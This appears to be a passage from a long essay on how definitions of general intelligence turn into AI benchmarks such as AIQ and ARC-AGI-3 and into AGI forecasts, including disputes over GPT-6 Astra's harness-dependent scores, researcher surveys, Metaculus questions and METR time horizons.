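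An examiner can apply this test by giving the system a series of related tasks and measuring whether it learns each new one faster. A good chess player usually picks up shogi faster than someone who has never played a board game. AlphaZero, by contrast, began shogi from random play, even though another network had already mastered chess. The giant table would appear to need no time to learn any task, because somebody did the work in advance, so the examiner must also count the time spent preparing the system.

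A change of goal during a task is easier still to test. Halfway through a game of chess, the examiner could ask the player to lose as quickly as possible, or to get a knight into the far corner. A person can switch at once. Deep Blue could not have switched until engineers rewrote the way it evaluated positions. AlphaZero's network estimates the chance of winning, so it is a poor guide to moving a knight into the corner. Even MuZero's learned model is specialised, because its training rewarded it for predicting scores and good moves, not for representing the whole board. The model may therefore lack information that was irrelevant to the old goal but matters for the new one.

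Legg and Hutter's score already includes changes of goal, since some computable environments signal a new source of reward partway through. But testing whether a system can change goals does not exclude brute force. Levin search receives its goal as a program that checks candidate solutions, so it can pursue a new goal as soon as someone supplies a new checker, though it still needs an impractical amount of computation.

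The remaining sign is a model that the system can reuse for many purposes, like the newcomer's map of the town. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the newcomer Beth and the person who memorises routes Alice. Alice may be quicker on the routes she has memorised, and Beth has to spend longer planning, but Beth is better placed to avoid rush-hour traffic or even to design the streets of another town.

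Strictly speaking, an examiner could find a model only by looking inside the agent. If the town has 100 destinations, there are 9,900 possible journeys, and if Alice had memorised them all, the examiner couldn't tell her from Beth on an ordinary day. The difference appears when something changes. If the council closes a street, Beth crosses out one line on her map and replans, while Alice needs a replacement for every route that used it.

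Alice could memorise those replacements too, but there would soon be too many. Suppose the town has 200 streets and the council closes ten at random. There are about 2 × 10^16 ways to do that, and each could require its own set of routes. If she still reaches every destination without hesitation, she is almost certainly working the routes out from some knowledge of how the streets connect. To conclude this, an examiner needs to know only one thing about her mind, that it cannot hold quadrillions of lists of directions.

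## What happens when the definitions become tests of AI systems

Legg and Hutter left the practical version of their test to future work, and Legg returned to it with the computer scientist Joel Veness. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they replaced the infinite sum over environments with a random sample and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs a much better-known series of tests based on his definition. Both groups had to decide things that the definitions leave open, such as how long a test lasts and what counts as part of the agent.

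### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness created each environment by generating a program at random, piece by piece, until they reached its end. Short programs come up more often this way, so nobody has to calculate a weight for each environment. The agent plays each sampled environment, and its AIQ is its average reward. The test avoids Kolmogorov complexity because nobody needs to know whether a program is the shortest one for its environment.

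Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine, and added a symbol that writes a random value. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, because it might never stop. They also ran each program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

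They compared this random agent with five others. The simplest kept an average reward for each action and ignored what it observed. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. After 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter tests, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

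Small changes to the reference machine, such as more symbols on its tape or a different order for reward and observation, made no qualitative difference. But these changes are much smaller than building the rules of chess into the machine, and Legg and Veness acknowledged that they had provided only one data point on the choice of reference machine. They also pointed out that such an experiment can show only that the theory behaves as expected when somebody approximates it, not that a test of intelligence is correct.

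AIQ did not become a standard test, perhaps because of its design. Playing 10,000 environments for 100,000 rounds each takes a billion actions. Legg and Veness already had to use fewer samples for MC-AIXI because it was slow, and a large language model would need far more computation per action. The environments also mean very little to people. Legg and Veness found many of the programs that define them incomprehensible at lengths of about 30 symbols or more.

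Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran a related test in 2011 with much smaller environments, and people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. That is plausible, but a test on which people cannot beat a very basic program does little to show how close machines are to human ability. Legg and Veness had considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in life, but they left this aside because such a machine would be far harder to build.

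Other researchers made different compromises. The C-test of 1998 tested sequence prediction instead of action in an environment, so it left out exploration. It also required a lot of computation: finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. The 2026 comparison of language models with an ideal predictor also tests prediction.

### Puzzles that people write

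Chollet's tests use tasks that people design. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and apply it to a new grid. This requires only basic notions, such as objects and simple geometry, that both people and machines can be expected to have. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

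*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's report on its newest test, also gives the history of the earlier ones. The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. This kind of specialised search, which the test was not meant to measure, remained the main approach for three years. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train on the examples in each task. OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, also made rapid progress around then.

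ARC Prize responded in 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. That year's winning team, from NVIDIA, scored 24%.

Keeping the test tasks private did not fully protect either version. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly named the colours that the numbers in the tasks stand for, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. It had evidently learned the colour code in training. Developers who can guess what the tasks will look like can train a model to do well even on a test of learning. They can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, until the private tasks are no longer very new to it. ARC Prize thinks this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it.

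ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has a handful of keys, an undo button or a pointer, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Legg and Hutter had accepted the drawback that an agent might fail because it never worked out the task, but ARC-AGI-3 is partly meant to measure the ability to do so.

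ARC Prize also had a practical way to check that each game was new. Suppose two games each need a 400-line program to solve. If one program of 400 lines or fewer could solve both, the designers treat the games as too similar. This check resembles Kolmogorov complexity but uses programs that people can write. To rule out lucky wins, ARC Prize had a random player press buttons for a million steps. The player was not supposed to beat any level after the introductory one.

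### Scoring a game against people

Chollet's formula compares what a system learns with the information it receives, which nobody can calculate for a real system. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves instead. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

(moves in the human baseline ÷ moves by the system)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 10 scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. The score for a game is an average of its level scores in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A system that doesn't finish the last level of a six-level game can therefore get at most 15/21, or 71%.

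The baseline matters a great deal because of the squaring. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder explained. ARC Prize later switched to the median player among those who finished the level, so that one lucky run could not set the baseline. Suppose the second-best player took 10 moves and the median player 14. A system that takes 20 moves would score 0.25 under the old rule and 0.49 under the new one.

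ARC Prize also lets a system score up to 1.15 on a level if it uses fewer moves than the baseline, which can make up for a lower score on another level. In a six-level game, a system that scores 1.15 on each of the first five levels can use 26% more moves than the baseline on the sixth and still get 100% for the game.

The claim that humans can solve all of the games means only that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public and lists the results for the 25 public games. People attempted those games 342 times and completed them 145 times, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did. The baseline for each level excludes players who got stuck on it, so a system that matches the baseline throughout does considerably better than a typical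 participant.

The score counts only moves made in the game, so it penalises brute force there but not in computation. A system can think for as long as it likes, run through thousands of imagined moves or write a search program, and none of this counts towards its score. Levin search would be too slow to finish, but a system that has worked out the rules of a game could find the shortest solution by exhaustive search and look very efficient. ARC Prize chose to count moves so that it could measure people and machines in the same unit. Yudkowsky's version of efficiency also includes computing, so it would need a different test.

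### One model, two scores

Nearly every AI system failed ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting.

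| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Being able to build on its earlier work evidently mattered more than how much reasoning it did on each move. The adapter also cut the cost of running Astra at the highest setting from $26,098 to $17,332.

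The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its headline. OpenAI had found earlier that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. Tripling its official score of 7.8% would give only about 23%, so most of the gap between 7.8% and 99.9% must come from the model.

Whether the higher score is fair depends partly on what the harness adds. If a harness contains the solution, the score reflects the work of the person who wrote it. The technology site Noqta describes a harness that engineers built around particular public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. Noqta also reports Chollet's rule, which forbids harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning is allowed under this rule because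 the setting itself contains no information about the games.

ARC Prize reports both scores and says they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

The adapter seems the better choice for measuring how capable the system is. In Legg and Hutter's framework, a model with its memory and a model without it are two different agents. People in the study could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Making them forget it after every move and rely on notes would reveal something about their note-taking, but would probably underestimate their ability to learn a game.

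With the adapter, on the maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines that solved the games to need many more moves than people. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the objects, rules and plans in a game. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize credits that result to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no tools. But Astra devised the solvers and planners itself while learning unfamiliar games, so they still count as evidence of general capability.

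People are still much cheaper. They cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses, whereas the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. It is also unclear whether the games mainly test what their designers intended. ARC Prize meant the reasoning to be the hard part, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) concludes that perception, not planning, governs performance.

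### Whether AGI had arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing for Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*.

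Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a level of evidence that would settle the matter, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. It cites evidence from earlier GPT models for two of these tests: Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it. For learning unfamiliar games, it cites both of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. It adds that nobody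 had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a harder standard. They listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Despite Astra's near-perfect score, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because its games, unlike the world, are closed and predictable.

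Other researchers disagreed. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that he still dates AGI to the first large language models. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach thought that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. Goertzel, who was using Astra, said it only did things he could do himself, but faster.

These people mostly disagreed about what "AGI" means, not about what Astra could do. Agüera y Arcas was asking about breadth, Bach about efficiency in learning, and Marcus about achievement at a high level. A system can have plenty of one and little of another, so the verdicts can all be right under their own definitions. But a reader who doesn't know which definition the speaker has in mind can't tell what the speaker means by "AGI". That is a real problem with announcing AGI without defining it, but not with the definitions themselves.

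Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which would require Astra to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra completed 59.3% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, and 41.4% of AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows. We can't tell from these figures whether Astra outperforms people without human scores on the same tasks.

The Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Days after the launch, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. A company with one system for discovery and another for checking has both abilities, but that doesn't mean that either system has both. As with AlphaZero, the result of the test depends on what counts as the agent.

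### Whether generality can be found in the scores

Testing AI systems may not require a definition of intelligence. Psychologists still disagree about what intelligence is, but their tests work fairly well. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern. His successors look for such a factor by calculating the single number per person that accounts for the most variation in all the scores. If every pair of ten tests correlated at 0.64, one number per person could account for about 68% of the variation.

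The strongest reply to the charge that general intelligence is too vague to be useful is to give many AI models many tests and see whether their scores rise and fall together. If they do, a general factor is a fact about the data, and researchers can find it without choosing a reference machine. The factor would also be fruitful in Chen's sense if it predicted how models do on tests that were not used to calculate it.

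A general factor would still leave the main question of this dispute open. Ten companies might each sell a bundle of ten programs, one for translation, one for chess and so on. The programs share nothing, but a company with a larger budget can make all ten better. Scores on the ten tasks would then correlate strongly across companies, and an analyst would find a large general factor even though no product has any general ability. This explanation is less of a worry for humans, because nobody built their skills separately.

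The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related objection to Spearman, arguing that tests could correlate because each draws on many small, independent abilities and they share some of them. If two tests each draw equally on 60 such abilities and have 20 in common, their scores correlate at about 0.33. The common factor is then a useful summary, but it does not correspond to any single thing in the mind.

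To tell whether a system is general or a bundle of separate skills, an examiner would have to change one thing inside it and see what else changes. If extra training in mathematics also makes a model better at planning a journey, the two skills have something in common, which correlations between skills across finished models cannot show.

Composite indices more simply combine several test results into one number. Goldstuck reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 66. Astra and Sol's scores differ substantially on other tests, so the index misses important differences between them. The figure for OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

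| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3, official harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |

Two models are far too few for a factor analysis, and a general factor could still account for most of the variation among hundreds of models. But someone choosing between these two would learn almost nothing from the index about the largest differences between them. Like any average over tasks, the index depends on how the tasks are weighted.

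### Generality without intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model*, by Ruchira Dhar, Ninell Oldenburg and Anders Søgaard, recommends measuring generality directly instead of intelligence. They found that models with higher ARC scores were not necessarily the ones users preferred when comparing answers in LMArena, or the ones that did best at practical tasks. They argue that intelligence tests rest on two assumptions that examiners do not need: that a fixed set of tasks can represent all others, and that success comes from a single hidden property.

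They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(t), with tasks t drawn from a distribution Q

where f(t) is how well the model does at task t, from 0 to 1. This is very nearly Legg and Hutter's formula, with tasks in place of environments and Q in place of the weights 2^(−K). It therefore brings back the question of who chooses Q. Dhar and her colleagues want examiners to specify a diverse and representative sample each time, which is sensible advice, but "representative" does the same work here that "wide range" did in 2007.

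Their argument for leaving out the hidden property is also weaker than it looks. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who trains the robot in all three sports succeeds, while the one who assumes only handball and badminton matter fails at polo. But the successful robot was trained in polo, so the example does not show how it would perform in a sport it was not trained in, such as tennis. When a robot faces a new sport, a buyer would most want to know whether its skill has some common source.

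The most useful part of their proposal is its measure of generality. Two models can have the same average when one fails only at hard tasks and the other fails unpredictably, so they want to plot success against difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes are spread along the difficulty scale. Generality is then 1 ÷ spread. Suppose that, of five tasks with difficulties from 1 to 5, one model solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, and another solves 1, 3 and 5. Using sums in place of the paper's integrals, the spreads are √2 and √8, so the first model scores 0.71 and the second 0.35. It seems right that the first model scores higher, since a user can rely on it up to a known difficulty.

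However, the measure is badly misleading on its own. A model that solves all five tasks has a spread of √10 and scores only 0.32, below the other two models, even though it can do everything they can. The score measures how predictable a model's limits are, and it is meaningful only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

It also needs a scale of difficulty, which is hard to find for systems as uneven as those of late 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office work. Few people would have guessed that the office work would be harder. *Huxiu's GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary by Hu Zhe on the launch, describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, granted staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four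 months.

One candidate for the scale is the length of a task. According to Hu, Astra, working alone, completes about 50% of tasks that are about 12 hours long and about 80% of tasks that are about 70 minutes long. Those are two points on the curve that Dhar and her colleagues want examiners to draw. The two lengths differ by a factor of about ten, which suggests that Astra's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. For any task between those lengths, a user cannot tell from its length alone whether Astra will finish it.

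## How the definition changes forecasts of AI

Anyone who forecasts when machines will match people has to decide what counts as a match. Surveys of AI researchers show that two descriptions of almost the same event can produce dates many decades apart.

### All tasks or all occupations

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 when machines could do the same for every occupation, which they called full automation of labour. Both groups had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

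The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents probably do not explain the gap.

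The researchers calculated these dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities and then averaging the curves, rather than by taking the middle answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. But the researchers used the same steps for both questions, so these choices may have widened the gap but are unlikely to have created it.

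The gap also appears in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, in which respondents put full automation of labour 122 years away. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the results of the latest round, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations | Gap |
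|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Only about 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. These are reasons to distrust the dates, but they do not explain why the same community gives two such different dates.

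Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or thought about adoption despite the instructions.

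A further result suggests that a better definition would solve only part of the problem, because many respondents evidently had no settled forecast to report. Half were asked for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half were asked for its probability by a given year. For all tasks, answers to the first question put a 50% chance 17 years away and answers to the second put it 34 years away, although the definition was identically worded in both.

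### A scale without a threshold

A goal-based definition doesn't give forecasters an event whose date they can predict. Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, places agents on a scale, but no particular score makes an agent generally intelligent. Asking when AI will reach intelligence in this sense is like asking when a child will reach height, rather than when the child will reach 150 centimetres. A forecaster would have to choose a threshold score, and nobody knows what a human would score.

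The choice of definition affects forecasts less when AI progresses faster. Suppose AI scores 40 out of 100 on some agreed test and gains 5 points a year. People whose definition sets the threshold at 60 would expect to wait four years, and those who set it at 90 would expect to wait ten. If progress doubles to 10 points a year, the waits fall to two and five years, so the disagreement shrinks from six years to three.

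Forecasters therefore add their own thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an unusually demanding one. To count as AGI for its panel, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay AGI in this sense. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

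In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave 2050 as the date AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Together, the two answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the overall chance reaches 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panellists agree that it has, so the panel was also forecasting a vote.

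A poll with a looser definition gave very different results. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside their original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said that such AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The comparison is imperfect because the poll was small, it reached different people, and OpenAI had released Astra since the panel answered. But the results differ in the expected direction, because it is much easier to believe that a system can do "a wide range" of tasks than that it can do the work of every occupation.

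### Two questions on Metaculus

Another way to set a threshold is to list the tests a system must pass. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two long-running questions that do this, one about "weakly general" AI and one about general AI.

The weak version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 and requires a single system to do four things. It must pass a form of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns using common sense, and do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The system must be unified rather than a set of four separate programs, so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe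 what it is doing in the game.

The full version requires a harder, two-hour Turing test in which the judges can also send images and sound. The system must also answer exam questions in many academic subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and use a robot body to assemble a model car from instructions. The model car task makes this partly a forecast about robotics, which most human-based definitions of AGI leave out.

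The table gives the median forecasts on three dates. The February 2025 medians come from an earlier copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Metaculus still listed both questions as open in October 2026. Forecasters first pushed back their predicted date for general AI by almost a year, then brought it forward by more than two and a half years. Their predicted date for weakly general AI moved by less than two months in all, while AI systems went from failing research-level mathematics to nearly mastering the standard test of it.

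The likely reason is that a question with four requirements resolves only when a system has met the last of them. Forecasters who think AI can already converse and do school mathematics only have to forecast when it will meet the Atari game requirement and whether anyone will run the test. The weak question was still open after 18 October 2025, which was an earlier median forecast according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money betting market. One trader there bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule about a unified system.

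A list can also be too easy. Another market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, raises the concern that a rigid system that can't develop new capabilities might pass all the tests for general AI. This is the problem of the bundle of specialists again, since the tests have been public for years. A fixed list therefore gives forecasters a question that can eventually be settled, but that may happen well before or well after AI becomes generally capable.

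### Forecasting effects, task lengths and research speed

Some forecasters avoid the word AGI and ask what AI will do to the world. The best-known alternative is transformative AI, which usually means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in economic quantities. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the American economy grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

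People can check a forecast of AI's effect on growth or unemployment without agreeing on what intelligence is, because governments already measure both. But economic effects have the same drawbacks here as in OpenAI's charter. They depend on whether people are allowed to use a capable system, and a narrow invention can produce them too. They also often lag behind what machines can do.

One study described AI's capabilities first and then asked economists to forecast the effects. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. If that happened, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from about 61.9% to 59.3%. This 2.6-point drop is large by historical standards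 but small relative to the capabilities described, which suggests that economists expect much to depend on adoption.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert three hours. Unlike a score out of 100, the time horizon has no maximum, so it stays useful after models pass any particular level.

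Forecasts of the 80% horizon can also fail quickly, whereas the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute will have to wait decades to learn whether 2050 was a good date for AGI. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

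The time horizon covers only software tasks, so it doesn't measure breadth. A model that can work for hours on a program may lose track much sooner when it has to run a shop. The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a machine, since a long calculation may be trivial for a computer and a short errand may be impossible.

A third kind of threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes a speed-up or only expects one. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

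Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

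This threshold can help a company decide when to tighten its precautions, because faster research leaves less time to prepare for what comes next. But it is a poor measure of general capability, since a system that could only improve AI models might cross it, while a very broad system that was mediocre at research would not. Outsiders also cannot check a forecast about it if the company keeps the evidence private.

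### What 18 months of forecasts got wrong

Precise questions let people find out who was right. In October 2026, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. These included Todd's own forecasts, some of which he had made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
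| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
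| AI's solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of researchers surveyed in 2024) | September 2026 |

The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd's revenue forecast may have been too high, and he and most others were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

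Todd attributes many of his misses to uncertainty about the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the slower and faster trends. He also misjudged how scores rise from a low base. A test score that doubles every year from 2% reaches 64% after five years, while a forecaster who adds two points a year expects 12%. Because the six rows of the table partly repeat one mistake about the pace of progress, they do not count as six independent pieces of evidence. Todd also chose which forecasts to score.

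Scoring exposed that mistake, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected it. Nobody can score a forecast that AI will "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" by 2030, because a believer and a sceptic could both claim to have been right.

It is harder to judge whether the questions tracked general capability, but there is some evidence that they did within mathematics. FrontierMath consists of hard problems with known answers, and the systems that mastered it soon went on to solve problems that nobody had solved before, hundreds of them by October 2026. Todd had expected a large gap between solving problems like FrontierMath's and having new ideas, but the systems moved from one to the other quickly.

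But computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes these subjects unusually well suited to training and testing AI. Revenue is evidence that customers find the systems useful, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of work they are useful for. The share of tasks done with AI's help, the item in the table closest to everyday employment, beat its forecast by less than two percentage points. A forecaster who had known every FrontierMath score in advance could still have been badly wrong about the economy. The precise questions measured several abilities well, but anyone who wants to combine them into a single judgment of generality has to decide how much each should count.

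### When a loose definition is good enough

Some experts have refused to predict when AI will reach human level. In MIRI's essay, Muehlhauser cites Pat Hayes, a former president of the main American AI association, who called the question unanswerable because he did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion. Muehlhauser disagreed because he thought that precision often comes at the end of an inquiry. Mathematicians, for example, used numbers for millennia before they defined them properly.

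Muehlhauser's comparison with self-driving cars uses several borderline cases. In 1995, a car called Navlab crossed the United States, steering itself for 98.2% of the way. Google's later cars drove more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident but struggled in snow. People could see that engineers were making progress without deciding whether any of these cars was truly self-driving. But Muehlhauser added that a term is useless if it carries no information.

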